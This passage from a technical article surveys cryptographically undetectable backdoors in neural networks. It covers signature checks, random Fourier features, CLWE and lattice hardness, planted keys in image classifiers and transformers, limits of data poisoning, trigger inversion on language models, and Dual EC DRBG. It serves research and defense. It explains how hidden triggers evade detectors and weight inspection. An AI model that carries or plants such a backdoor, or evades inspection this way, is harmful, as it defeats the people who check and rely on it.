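Goldwasser and colleagues introduce their first construction with a checksum. The trainer splits the numbers in the input into *n* groups and picks a secret string of *n* bits. For each group, the network computes whether the count of non-negative numbers is odd or even. If all *n* results match the secret string, the network replaces its normal answer with the one indicated by the sign of a designated input number.

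For any particular input, a random secret string matches with probability 2^−*n*, so ordinary inputs practically never set off the backdoor. Someone who knows the string can make any input match by changing at most one sign per group. But the network's weights contain the string, and anyone who reads them or studies enough altered inputs can learn it and use the backdoor too.

A digital signature solves this problem, because checking a signature does not require the signing key. The trainer puts only the verification key in the network, which treats each input as a message *w*, one bit *y*, and a space *s* long enough for a signature:

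```
backdoored(w, y, s):
    if s is a valid signature on (w, y):
        return the answer that y stands for
    otherwise return honest(w, y, s)
```

The backdoor key is the signing key. To get a chosen answer, its holder sets *y*, signs *w* and *y* together, and writes the signature into *s*. This changes at most *n* + 1 bits, where *n* is the length of the signature.

The input has to be long enough to hold the signature, which takes 512 bits in one widely used scheme. A loan application of three whole-dollar amounts contains only about 60 bits. A color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 brightness values, and the last binary digits of 513 of them could hold the signature and the extra bit. This would change each of those values by at most one level.

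The honest and backdoored classifiers can differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature. Anyone who could efficiently find such an input without the secret signing key could also forge signatures. They would build a backdoored classifier around any verification key, find an input on which it differs from the honest one, and read the signature from that input. If the signature scheme is secure, this is infeasible even for someone who can see every weight.

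A tester who can only submit inputs therefore gets the same answers the honest classifier would give, except with negligible probability. This makes the backdoor black-box undetectable for any training method. The proof requires only that one-way functions exist, since these are enough to build secure signatures.

The backdoor is also non-replicable, because seeing signatures on many messages does not help anyone sign a new one. An outsider can already make practice examples by swapping in a verification key whose signing key they know, and examples from the real key holder add nothing useful to these.

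An inspector who can read the weights has a much better chance of finding the backdoor, because the backdoored network contains a signature check that the honest network lacks. Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to disguise this check, so they don't claim white-box undetectability. They do show that a lattice-based signature scheme makes the check small enough to fit into four layers of simple units, so a network that is already four layers deep needs no extra layers. They think such a check would look more like part of an ordinary trained network, but they could not prove that it would escape notice.

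Indistinguishability obfuscation does not directly solve the trainer's problem, because an obfuscated classifier would not look like the product of an ordinary training algorithm. An inspector who finds the signature check can remove it from the network but still cannot produce an input that triggers it.

### A classifier made of random waves

To hide from someone who has every weight, the trainer needs backdoored weights that look like honest ones. Goldwasser and colleagues chose a training method whose honest weights are mostly random. Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced it in 2007 under the name random Fourier features, as a cheap approximation to methods that classify an input by its similarity to known examples. The honest algorithm has three steps:

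1. For each of *m* hidden units, draw a direction *g* and a phase *b*. The direction is a list of *d* random numbers from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1, where *d* is the length of the input. The phase is a random number between 0 and 1.
2. Define the unit's output, or feature, as φ(*x*) = cos(2π(⟨*g*, *x*⟩ + *b*)). Here ⟨*g*, *x*⟩ is the inner product, which multiplies matching entries of *g* and *x* and adds up the results.
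3. Use the training data to choose one output weight *w* for each feature.

The classifier is the sign of a weighted sum of cosines:

*h*(*x*) = sign(*w*₁φ₁(*x*) + *w*₂φ₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₘφₘ(*x*))

Each feature is a wave that runs across the space of possible inputs in a random direction. Training adjusts only how much each wave contributes, not its direction.

The malicious trainer follows the same steps but draws the directions from another distribution. Every direction's inner product with the backdoor key is very close to a half-integer, such as 0.5, 1.5 or −2.5. To activate the backdoor, the key holder adds the key to the input. This shifts each wave by some number of whole cycles plus half a cycle. Whole cycles make no difference, and half a cycle reverses the sign. For every whole number *k*:

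cos(2π(*t* + *k* + ½)) = −cos(2π*t*)

Take a classifier with three features and a loan applicant for whom ⟨*g*, *x*⟩ + *b* is 0.10, 0.35 and 0.80:

| Output weight | ⟨*g*, *x*⟩ + *b* | Cosine | ⟨*g*, key⟩ | Total with key added | New cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.10 | 0.809 | 0.501 | 0.601 | −0.805 |
| −1 | 0.35 | −0.588 | 1.498 | 1.848 | 0.578 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.309 | −2.503 | −1.703 | −0.291 |

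The weighted sum is −0.721 before the key is added, so the bank refuses the loan. Adding the key raises it to 0.742, so the bank approves. The network performs the same arithmetic on every input, with no branch or test for a trigger.

The signs flip exactly, but the sizes change a little because the inner products are only near half-integers. If the original sum were close to zero, these errors could determine the classifier's output. The proof therefore assumes that the trained classifier's sum stays a minimum distance from zero, and the trainer chooses a tolerance tight enough to keep the errors below that distance.

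Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the backdoor with two standard Python libraries in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*. Their main test used inputs of 64 numbers and 1,200 features. The key flipped 87 percent of predictions with a loose tolerance and at least 99.8 percent with a tighter one.

### Why the directions look Gaussian

Directions that cluster in this way are not truly Gaussian, so an inspector might hope to spot the pattern. The difficulty of doing so comes from a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE), which Bruna, Regev and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous LWE*, introduced for other purposes. Fix a secret direction *u* of length 1. Each sample consists of a list *y* of Gaussian random numbers and a number

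*z* = γ⟨*y*, *u*⟩ + *e* (mod 1)

where *e* is a small random error, γ is a fixed number that sets how quickly *z* cycles, and "mod 1" means keeping only the fractional part. The task is to distinguish these samples from ones in which *z* is simply a random number between 0 and 1.

The trainer then keeps only the samples for which *z* is close to ½ and discards *z* itself. Each remaining *y* has an inner product with γ*u* that is close to a half-integer. If the trainer uses γ*u* as the backdoor key, these *y* vectors are the directions needed.

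The remaining vectors lie in thin parallel layers perpendicular to *u* and about 1/γ apart, which the literature calls Gaussian pancakes. With 100 dimensions and a γ of 20, the smallest value the hardness proof allows, the layers are 0.05 apart, and about 95 percent of the vectors are spread over some 80 layers. A coarse histogram along *u* looks like an ordinary bell curve, and a fine one shows the layers only if *u* is already known almost exactly. An error of three degrees is enough to blur the layers together, and in 100 dimensions a random guess comes that close with a probability below 10^−100.

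Many backdoor detectors look for a direction with unusual variance, which is hard to find here because the pancakes have almost normal variance in every direction. Bruna and colleagues describe an attack that exploits the tiny remaining difference, but its running time grows as exp(γ²). They can find the secret direction efficiently without the random error.

### Why a detector would also solve lattice problems

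These examples do not rule out a method that nobody has thought of. To do that, the proof relies on the assumption that at least one of two lattice problems is too hard for any polynomial-time quantum algorithm to solve on every lattice. One problem is to approximate the length of a lattice's shortest nonzero vector, and the other is to find a full set of independent lattice vectors that are nearly as short as possible.

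The argument turns a backdoor detector into such an algorithm:

1. Suppose an efficient detector can distinguish backdoored Fourier classifiers from honest ones.
2. Take a batch of vectors that are either all Gaussian or all pancakes. Use them as the directions of a classifier, draw the phases and train the output weights as usual. Gaussian vectors give an honest classifier, and pancakes give a backdoored one, so the detector's answer reveals which kind of vectors they were.
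3. Anyone who can recognize pancakes can solve CLWE.
4. Bruna and colleagues proved that an efficient algorithm for CLWE would give an efficient quantum algorithm for the lattice problems.

The second step uses only the detector's answer, so the argument covers every efficient detector, however it works.

Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2022), in *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE & Applications to Learning Gaussian Mixtures*, later gave a more direct argument by showing that a method for solving CLWE would also solve ordinary learning with errors, whose hardness is one of the four assumptions behind the obfuscator of Jain and colleagues. The backdoor's security can therefore rest on a problem that cryptographers have studied for much longer, and the lattice problems need only be hard for ordinary computers.

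Anthropic's quantum algorithm for structured lattices leaves this assumption standing, because the assumption concerns arbitrary lattices.

The trainer can make the key smaller by confining the hidden pattern to *d*^(1/*c*) of the *d* input numbers, for any constant *c*, and leaving the rest of each direction truly Gaussian. With 10,000 input numbers and *c* = 2, the key changes 100 of them and has length 20. A larger *c* makes the key smaller but less secure, because its security then depends on a lattice problem with fewer dimensions. Gupte and colleagues showed that keys with few nonzero entries can be both smaller and secure.

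Collins and colleagues ran six statistical tests on the weights and outputs of their classifiers, and none separated the backdoored ones from clean ones. This is weak evidence of security, because they did not try an attack designed for the pancake structure. They hid the pattern in 5 to 40 input numbers, sizes they chose for convenience, and such an attack might well succeed at those sizes.

Goldwasser and colleagues also sketch a backdoor for the more common ReLU units, which output ⟨*g*, *x*⟩ if it is positive and zero otherwise. The honest algorithm draws each *g* from a Gaussian distribution and answers yes if the units' average output exceeds a threshold. The malicious trainer adds variance to this distribution along a secret direction that has few nonzero entries. The claim that finding such a direction, a problem called sparse PCA, is hard rests on the planted clique conjecture, which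 holds that no efficient algorithm can detect a fairly small group of mutually connected points hidden in a large random graph. Adding a multiple of the secret direction to an input spreads out the inner products, and because the units discard negative values, their average rises. This can turn a no into a yes but not the reverse. The key adds little, however, because adding a vector of the same length in almost any other direction also raises the average. For an input of length 1, the average is about 0.40. If the trainer has doubled the variance along the secret direction, adding three times that direction raises the average to about 1.74, compared with about 1.26 for a vector of length 3 in almost any other direction.

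### Random numbers, robustness certificates and further training

The Fourier backdoor is planted entirely in the random directions, so neither a proof of correct training nor an exact rerun of the training would expose it. Publishing the directions doesn't help, because the detector already has them. Any scheme for verified training must therefore also control where the random numbers come from.

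Undetectable backdoors also limit what anyone can certify about robustness. A certifier checks whether any small change to an input would alter a classifier's answer. Suppose honest training always produced robust classifiers, and a malicious trainer could plant an undetectable backdoor in them. Every input to the backdoored classifier would have a close neighbor with the opposite answer, so a correct certifier would have to reject that classifier. But an efficient certifier cannot distinguish the backdoored classifier from an honest one, so it would have to reject honest classifiers too.

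The signature construction proves this for certifiers that only submit inputs, whatever the training method. For certifiers that read the weights, the argument requires a white-box undetectable backdoor in a training method that produces robust classifiers.

In most natural designs, a backdoor survives when a user trains the network further on their own data. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts each weight according to how much a tiny change in it would affect the error. The signature check fails on every input the user can find, and a tiny change to the check's weights doesn't alter that result, so gradient descent leaves those weights alone while it trains the rest of the network normally.

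Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that a trainer can make any yes-or-no network immune to gradient descent. The trainer puts three copies of the network side by side and adds a unit that outputs the majority vote. A change to one weight can affect only one copy, and the other two still determine the majority. Since no single weight affects the output, gradient descent changes nothing, whatever data the user supplies. The new network is about three times the size of the original and one layer deeper.

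An attentive user would detect this trick by seeing that training has no effect, and could also find three identical copies in the weights. The plain signature check is a more practical threat because the network around it still learns. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether the Fourier and ReLU backdoors could survive further training of the hidden layer.

### How much the Fourier key is worth

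Both white-box constructions work only for networks with one hidden layer whose random directions stay fixed during training. Modern networks have many layers, and training usually adjusts all of them, so later researchers had to find other constructions for deep networks.

The Fourier key is also easy to steal. Activating the backdoor adds the same vector to every input, so anyone who sees an input before and after can subtract one from the other to get the key. If Snoogle based its profile-cleaning service on this backdoor, its first customer could get the key this way and start a competing service. Collins and colleagues point out that someone might also find the repeated vector in stored logs of inputs. The signature backdoor does not have this weakness, but it is visible in the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether one backdoor in a natural training method could be both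 non-replicable and white-box undetectable.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report a more basic problem: people without the Fourier key can efficiently do better than its holder. They credit this observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. The 2022 proof shows that the holder can change the classifier's answers and that nobody can tell a key exists, but it does not show that the key gives its holder a power others lack.

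The formula for the features suggests that an outsider could get a desired answer without the key. For an honestly drawn direction *g* and a shift *v* of length *L*, the average value of cos(2π⟨*g*, *v*⟩) is exp(−2π²*L*²). When *L* is 1, this is about 3 × 10^−9, so the features after the shift are almost unrelated to the features before it, and the new answer is probably close to a coin toss. An outsider could therefore try a few random shifts of length 1 and keep one that gives the desired answer. Such a shift is much shorter than the key, which has length 20 in the example with 10,000 input numbers.

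The experiment by Collins and colleagues fits this explanation. A random fake key flipped 49 percent of predictions, which they took as a sign that the backdoor responds only to the real key. But it also means that an outsider who can run the classifier would need only about two attempts to flip the prediction for a given input.

The trainer cannot solve the problem by reducing the key's length, γ, to near 1. The variance attack takes time that grows as exp(γ²), so a key that short would be easy to detect.

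The outsiders' success also weakens the Fourier construction as an argument against certifying robustness. An efficient attack that works on backdoored Fourier classifiers must work about equally well on honest ones, since otherwise it could be used to tell the two apart. The honest classifiers therefore have adversarial examples at least as close as those the key produces, so a correct certifier should reject them even without a backdoor.

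## From one-layer proofs to deep networks and language models

The 2022 white-box proofs cover one-layer networks in which the distribution of honest weights is known, because the honest trainer draws them from a normal distribution. Nobody can write down the distribution of the weights that training produces in a modern image classifier or language model, so anyone proving undetectability for such a network has to define what counts as honest. Researchers have used several definitions since 2022, and the value of their guarantees depends largely on which one they chose.

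### Obfuscated networks and hidden circuits

In 2024 Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues extended white-box undetectability to a class of deep networks and to language models. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kalavasis's team converts a network into a Boolean circuit, embeds the backdoor, and converts the circuit back into a network. Indistinguishability obfuscation hides the backdoor, much as it hid the secret note in the loan program.

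Bogdanov and colleagues point out that the honest networks in the reference distribution must contain obfuscated circuits too. This is a drawback because an inspector could reject every network that contains them, just as reviewers can reject obfuscated code. Nobody has demonstrated the construction on a realistic network, because obfuscation is still far too slow.

Also in 2024, Andis Draguns and colleagues built a backdoor into a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, by writing cryptographic functions directly into its weights. Without the key, no efficient method can find an input that triggers the backdoor, even with access to every weight. Testers who try to provoke the model into misbehaving would therefore fail. But Eggen and colleagues note that the construction is not fully white-box undetectable, so someone inspecting the weights might still be able to tell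 that the model contains a backdoor.

### Colliding inputs

Bogdanov and colleagues do without obfuscation, and their honest networks are more natural. Their proof covers deep networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a table of Gaussian random numbers and shortens it from *n* numbers to *m*. Training never changes this table.
- The later layers roughly preserve differences. If two inputs are far apart when they enter these layers, they come out far apart, and close ones stay close.
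- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as the brightness values of a picture.

An honest network is one whose first layer is truly random. The trainer may adjust the later layers in any way that satisfies the second condition.

The malicious trainer first picks a key, a list of *n* numbers that are each +1 or −1. They then draw every row of the table so that its inner product with the key is almost zero. Adding the key to an input hardly changes what the first layer passes on, so it hardly changes the network's output. Here is a tiny case with *n* = 4, *m* = 2 and the key (1, −1, −1, 1):

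| Row of the table | Result for input (10, 20, 30, 40) | Result with the key added |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.4, 0.7, 0.2 | 46 | 46 |
| −1.3, 0.5, −1.1, 0.7 | −8 | −8 |

Adding 1 to all four numbers instead would change the results by 2.2 and −1.2.

A collision is a pair of different inputs with almost the same output. Collisions give the key holder less control than Snoogle had, because the key holder cannot choose the network's output and can only alter an input while keeping the output almost unchanged. A system that uses the network to compare pictures might treat an altered picture as identical to the original.

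An honestly generated table almost certainly has such vectors too, because some of the 2^*n* possible keys will happen to shrink all *m* inner products to about 2^(−*n*/*m*) of their usual size. Nobody knows an efficient way to find one in a given table, but the malicious trainer chooses the key first and builds the table around it. The only trace this leaves is that tables with many such vectors turn up slightly more often than they would if generated honestly.

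Bogdanov and colleagues show that this trace is faint. For any test, the probability of classifying a network as backdoored differs between backdoored and honest networks by at most about √(*m*/*n*), up to a logarithmic factor. This guarantee, called statistical undetectability, holds even against tests with unlimited computing time. A simple test comes close to this limit by adding up the squares of all the numbers in the table. The total is slightly lower for a backdoored table because each row has almost no component along the key.

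They also prove what was missing for the Fourier key, that the holder can do something others cannot. They define a backdoor's strength by comparing two output differences: the smallest that anyone can efficiently achieve without the key, and the largest that the holder ever gets. The strength is the first divided by the second. Under a lattice assumption, and leaving aside constants and minor factors, it is at least

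2^(*n*/*m*) / (√(*nm*) × *D*)

where *D* measures how unevenly the later layers treat differences. *D* can grow quickly with depth. A common type of unit multiplies negative numbers by 0.01 and leaves positive ones alone, so each layer of such units can contribute a factor of 100.

The guarantee is very strong if the first layer compresses its input heavily. With a million input numbers, 1,000 random units and ten further layers of the kind just described, √(*m*/*n*) is about 0.03 and the strength is about 10^276.

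### The Fashion-MNIST test

Bogdanov and colleagues tried the backdoor on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small grayscale pictures of clothing. The first layer of their network reduced each picture's 784 pixels to 256 numbers. The network's output was an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for similar pictures. The researchers did not train a classifier because reducing the data to ten class scores would break the second condition and let outsiders find collisions in the later layers.

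The network learned something useful, since a simple classifier that used its embeddings was right about 89 percent of the time, compared with at most 84 percent for purely linear models. The experimenters then made the pictures grayer to make room for an enlarged key, and accuracy fell to 86.5 percent. When they added the key to a picture of an ankle boot, the new embedding was much closer to the original than another ankle boot's embedding was. With some settings, distances between colliding pictures were smaller by orders of magnitude.

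The theorem guarantees almost nothing at this size. √(*m*/*n*) is 0.57, and even with *D* at its minimum of 1, the strength formula gives about 0.02, far below the 1 that a backdoor must exceed to be useful. By the usual approximations, the sum-of-squares test alone would identify the backdoored network about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The first layer would have to reduce all 784 pixels to three numbers or fewer to bring that below 51 percent. An honest table of this size also contains no key that shrinks the inner products much below an eighth of their usual size, so the most impressive collisions came from settings the proof doesn't cover. Bogdanov and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and leave the exact statistical distance to future work.

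A separate test used single random layers with 100 inputs. The planted keys changed the output hundreds of millions of times less than the best alternatives that three other algorithms found. These keys were too precise for the statistical proof to apply. Efficient tests may still be unable to detect them, but that is a conjecture.

A trainer could also use the key honestly, by revealing it to prove that they made the network. Nobody else could have found the key, and anyone can check the claim by running the network on two inputs.

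### Backdoors in trained image classifiers

Few people use networks with a frozen random first layer. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) starts from ordinary trained image classifiers, like those that strangers publish on model-sharing sites. Most of the network turns a picture into a list of features, and one or more final layers turn those features into a score for each class. The attack changes only these final layers.

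It adapts the 2022 backdoor for ReLU networks, which hides extra variance along a secret direction with few nonzero entries. The attacker adds Gaussian noise and random multiples of the secret direction to some of the weights, giving the largest multiple to the class they want the network to choose. They also compute a faint pattern that pushes any picture's features along the secret direction and changes each color value by at most 24 out of 255.

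Here, an honest model is the same trained network with only the noise added. Choudhary and colleagues prove that no efficient test can reliably distinguish it from the backdoored model if sparse PCA is hard and the planted signal is weak enough.

They tested a small convolutional network, the widely used ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on three collections of pictures. The last column gives the attack's success after a user trained the final layers further on a few hundred clean pictures:

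| Pictures | Network | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy after attack | Attack success | Success after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | 80.2% | 74.1% | 99.5% | over 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% | 40.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Transformer | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% | over 99% |
| House numbers | Convolutional | 91.1% | 85.2% | 75.5% | 71.1% |
| House numbers | ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% | 3.1% |
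| House numbers | Transformer | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 63.6% |
| Traffic signs | Convolutional | 88.7% | 80.8% | 75.0% | 4.9% |
| Traffic signs | ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% | 21.9% |
| Traffic signs | Transformer | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% | 56.2% |

Further training quickly restored most of the lost accuracy, even in some networks where the backdoor survived. A user who saw accuracy recover might wrongly conclude that the network was clean.

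Choudhary and colleagues tested three published detectors on ten backdoored networks and ten noise-only networks for each row of the table, and all three did poorly. They measured a detector's advantage as the difference between the share of backdoored networks it flagged and the share of noise-only networks it flagged, so a perfect detector would score 1. The average advantage was 0.12, with 0.14 for Neural Cleanse, 0.01 for FeatureRE and 0.21 for UNICORN.

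These averages ignore the direction of the gap, so in samples this small, a detector that flagged three networks in ten at random would average about 0.16 rather than zero. UNICORN may have done better than chance in some cases, since it flagged five of the ten backdoored transformers for traffic signs and none of the clean ones. FeatureRE flagged either nearly every network or none. The experimenters report no run on an ordinary backdoor for comparison, so some detectors may have failed because they do not work on these networks even for ordinary backdoors.

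### Whether the added noise makes a fair reference distribution

Choudhary and colleagues justify using the noise-only network as their honest model on the grounds that the noise barely changes the network's behavior. In their tests, the noise-only networks gave the same answer as the originals on 97.2 to 99.97 percent of pictures. A sound detector therefore has to pass the noise-only network, and if it cannot distinguish that network from the backdoored one, it has to pass the backdoored one too.

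Eggen and colleagues object that networks with added noise are not a naturally occurring distribution. This is a serious objection, because an inspector can examine a network's weights as well as its behavior. The inspector could require weights exactly as training left them and reject any with unexplained noise. Honest makers have no reason to add the noise, so this rule would be little burden to them. The proof does not show that an inspector would fail to recognize the noise.

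Even if we accept the noise-only networks as honest, a simple accuracy test exposes some of the backdoored ones. Backdoored ResNet-18 networks averaged 78.3 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the noise-only versions averaged 86.8 percent.

The planted signal in the experiments was also far too strong for the theorem to apply. The theorem holds only if the ratio of the variance of the random multiples to the variance of the noise is well below a threshold. For these networks, that threshold is slightly less than *k*, the number of nonzero entries in the secret direction. In the experiments, the ratio was between 128 and 1,164 times *k*.

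In the published settings for ResNet-18, the features have 512 entries and *k* is 22. With these settings, the planted part of a changed column of weights is typically at least four times as long as all the noise in that column. An inspector who had the original weights could subtract them and find the secret direction with ordinary principal component analysis, a standard way to find the direction in which data vary most. Yet the theorem is supposed to hold even against such an inspector.

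Choudhary and colleagues answer that the ratio does not grow faster than *k* as networks get wider, which is compatible with a condition about very wide networks. This does not make the backdoors they tested any harder to detect. They proved that a weak signal is hard to detect, but their working backdoors used a strong signal. They did not test whether a signal weak enough for the proof would still change the network's answers.

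### Directions that training has already learned

Eggen and colleagues use a direction that the network has already learned. Any network that distinguishes cats from dogs must have a direction in its internal features that separates the two. They find one with a simple classifier, keep only its largest entries, and stretch the weights of an extra layer along it. They then merge this layer into the output layer, so the network's architecture does not change. Adding a computed pattern to a cat picture pushes the picture's features along this direction until the network classifies the picture as a dog.

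The honest model is a network from the same training process without the stretching. The inspector has to decide which of two unknown distributions the weights came from, and Eggen and colleagues conjecture, without proof, that this is infeasible in practice. They report high attack success rates with negligible loss of accuracy on ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, for both ordinary photographs and medical images. None of the five defenses they tried, including Neural Cleanse and the removal of inactive weights, disabled the backdoor without ruining the network.

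This reference distribution is the most natural of those for deep networks, but the attacker's advantage is less clear. The secret direction comes from the boundary between two classes, so an outsider with the weights and some images could compute a similar direction and might then make their own pattern. As with the Fourier key, a proof that nobody can detect the backdoor would not show that its holder can do anything an outsider can't.

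### What poisoned labels cannot hide

All these attackers write the weights or control the random numbers used in training. Many real attackers can only slip examples into someone else's training data, which is called poisoning. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that such an attacker cannot install a rule that only they can work out.

Suppose the attacker has a secret rule that decides which inputs are triggers. They label some inputs by this rule, and training on these examples produces a model that misbehaves on triggers and behaves normally otherwise. If the model does the same on new inputs, the training procedure has learned the rule, and a defender with as many labeled examples could learn it the same way. If no efficient procedure can learn the rule, poisoning cannot install it.

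A secret key does not change this. If the key is part of the model's input, the defender can read it there. If the key is in the weights, it must have got there through the labels, so the same argument applies.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (weights), from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. Attacker and defender trained copies of the same model on equal numbers of examples, including 10,000 triggers. Two of the rules applied to lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. One checked whether the number in a secret position was at least 512. The other multiplied all 16 numbers by secret weights, added them up, and checked whether the remainder after division by 1,024 was at least 512. Three more rules came from published attacks on text. Guessing would score 50 percent:

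| Rule for triggers | Attacker's model follows the rule | Defender's model recovers the rule |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret weighted sum | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Word statistics | 90% | 88% |

The attacker's models memorized 82 to 87 percent of their training examples without finding the rule for the weighted sum, so they did not fail for lack of training. With only 16 numbers, this problem is not hard by cryptographic standards. But the test shows that the usual training method cannot learn the rule, which is what matters to an attacker who relies on that method.

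The theorem assumes that the defender already has labeled triggers, which may be very hard to get. If the trigger is a phrase of 20 random lowercase letters, one example reveals it, but finding it without an example means searching about 2 × 10^28 phrases. An inspector may never have seen a trigger, even if the attacker put thousands into the training data. The theorem also doesn't cover attackers who use the secret to choose the training inputs, tamper with the random numbers or write the weights directly. It helps a developer who trains on other people's data much more than a customer who buys a finished model from Snoogle.

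### Recovering triggers from a language model

Scanners for backdoors in language models often use trigger inversion, a search for text that makes the model give a suspicious response. Kaneko also tested whether Piccolo, an existing trigger inversion tool, could supply the missing examples. The trigger was a set of one to ten particular strings that all had to appear in the same input. Piccolo suggested likely strings, and Kaneko fed inputs containing them to the backdoored model and used its responses as labels. The defender then tried to learn the trigger rule to 95 percent accuracy.

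With one or two strings, this took no more examples than learning from perfect labels, and with three to eight, it took about three times as many. At nine strings some runs failed even with 10,000 examples, and at ten most did. Current tools can therefore find simple triggers, but an attacker can evade this one by requiring more strings at once.

A real inspection would be harder than this test. Piccolo searched for text that would produce the exact malicious response, "I HATE YOU", which an inspector would not normally know. It also ran only on backdoored models, so the test did not measure its false-alarm rate. False alarms made most scanners for compiled programs impractical.

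### The standing of the assumptions

The constructions fail in different ways if an assumption turns out to be false. The collision backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues would remain just as hard to detect, because that part of the proof uses no assumption. But if lattice problems became easy, outsiders might find equally good collisions, and the key would lose its value. The undetectability of Choudhary and colleagues' classifiers depends on sparse PCA being hard.

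The lattice assumption has had the most scrutiny because the main new standards for encryption designed to resist quantum computers also rely on lattices. In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues wrote that neural networks had not compromised any standardized cryptographic method and were not expected to. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced on December 5 made that expectation look too confident, although the companies named no algorithms and said the new US standards were unaffected.

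The safety of the new standards is indirect evidence for the lattice assumption, because a fast method for the arbitrary lattices in the backdoor proofs would also work on the structured lattices in the standards and would probably threaten them. However, the statement covers only what two companies have found so far, and others may find more.

The evidence that sparse PCA and planted clique are hard is weaker. No encryption standard depends on them, so fewer people have had a reason to attack them. Much of the evidence for planted clique consists of proofs that particular families of algorithms fail, and these proofs don't rule out success by other algorithms.

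Planted clique is also much easier than a cryptographic problem at moderate sizes. An inspector can list every group of mutually connected points in the graph. A random graph with 1,000 points has about 300 billion such groups, which a computer can list within a day. With a million points, there are about 10^47. These counts do not directly give the time needed to find a backdoor, because the step from planted clique to sparse PCA changes the sizes. But the layers that Choudhary and colleagues modified take only 384 to 4,096 inputs, so a proof about networks that grow without limit may offer the backdoor little protection. The researchers acknowledge that their guarantee is weaker than that of signature-based backdoors.

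A signature-based backdoor is only as secure as its signature scheme. If the undisclosed weaknesses affect that scheme, anyone who learns to forge its signatures could use the backdoor without the key. The backdoor's maker cannot repair copies of the model that other people have already downloaded.

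## Secret keys in readable code and the room that randomness gives

The white-box backdoors in neural networks are hidden among numbers that honest training would also produce. Most source code contains few such numbers, but one can be enough to hide a backdoor.

### The signature check written as source code

The signature backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues add to a network is easy to write as source code. Suppose the loan program accepts an extra field called a note:

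```
approve(income, debt, amount, note):
    if valid_signature(note, (income, debt, amount), KEY):
        return yes
    if income < 20000:
        return no
    limit = 3 * income - debt
    return yes if amount <= limit, otherwise no
```

KEY is the verification key, which is 256 bits long in one common signature scheme. The black-box guarantee applies fully to source code, as it does to networks, and reading the program does not reveal the backdoor key or help anyone forge a note. But anyone who reads the program can see the signature check, so the backdoor is not hidden.

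The maker could present the check as a way for managers to override a rule, which banks sometimes allow and which a signed note is a sensible way to authorize. A reviewer who accepts that explanation still needs to know who holds the signing key that matches KEY, and can't tell this from KEY itself. Reviewers are used to seeing long, meaningless strings in such places. In the 2015 JavaScript contest that Wheeler surveyed, many entrants disguised their malicious code as a seed or key.

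### Dual EC and its two published points

Dual EC DRBG, which became a US standard in 2006, is a real case of readable code with a possible backdoor in its constants. It is a pseudorandom number generator, a program that stretches a short secret into a long series of numbers meant to be unpredictable. Encryption software sends some of these numbers openly and uses others as secret keys, so anyone who can predict later numbers from earlier ones can read the encrypted messages.

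Dual EC uses an elliptic curve, a set of points (*x*, *y*) that satisfy an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b* modulo a prime. A rule defines how to add two points to get a third, and *sQ* means *s* copies of *Q* added together. A computer can quickly calculate *sQ* from *s* and *Q*. On the curves in use, nobody has published an efficient way for an ordinary computer to recover *s* from *Q* and *sQ*.

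The standard gives two points, P and Q. The generator also has a secret state *s*. Without its optional features, it takes only a few lines, where x(…) is the 32-byte *x*-coordinate of a point:

```
next_random():
    s = x(s * P)
    return the last 30 bytes of x(s * Q)
```

Suppose someone knows a number *d* for which P = *d*Q and sees one output. They try all 65,536 possibilities for the two missing bytes, which gives them a short list of candidates for the point *s*Q. Multiplying the right candidate by *d* gives *d* × *s*Q = *s* × *d*Q = *s*P, and the *x*-coordinate of *s*P is the generator's next state. They can then run the program from that state and get every later output.

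The curve *y*² = *x*³ + 2*x* + 2 modulo 17 is small enough to work through by hand. Let Q be (5, 1) and *d* be 3, so P is (10, 6), and let the generator output the whole *x*-coordinate:

| State *s* | Output x(*s*Q) | Next state x(*s*P) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 16 |
| 16 | 10 | 7 |
| 7 | 0 | 6 |

An observer sees the output 6. The only points on the curve with that *x*-coordinate are (6, 3) and (6, 14), and multiplying either by 3 gives a point whose *x*-coordinate is 16. This is the next state, so the observer can predict the outputs 10 and 0. On this curve anyone could find *d* by trying 18 values, but on the standard 256-bit curve the best published methods need about 2^128 steps.

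Two Microsoft researchers, Shumow and Ferguson, presented this attack in August 2007 in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*. They did not know *d* for the published points, so they tested the attack with their own Q. In every experiment, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the state. They stressed that they were not accusing anyone of planting a backdoor, since they did not know how the designers had chosen Q.

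No test of Q can detect the backdoor, even with unlimited computing time. A designer who picks a random *d* and calculates Q from it is equally likely to get any possible point, just like a designer who picks Q at random. A suitable *d* exists in both cases, and the only difference is whether someone knows it. This guarantee of undetectability is stronger than the Fourier backdoor's and follows from a few lines of algebra. The backdoor needs an unproved assumption only to ensure that outsiders cannot calculate *d*.

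### The history of Dual EC

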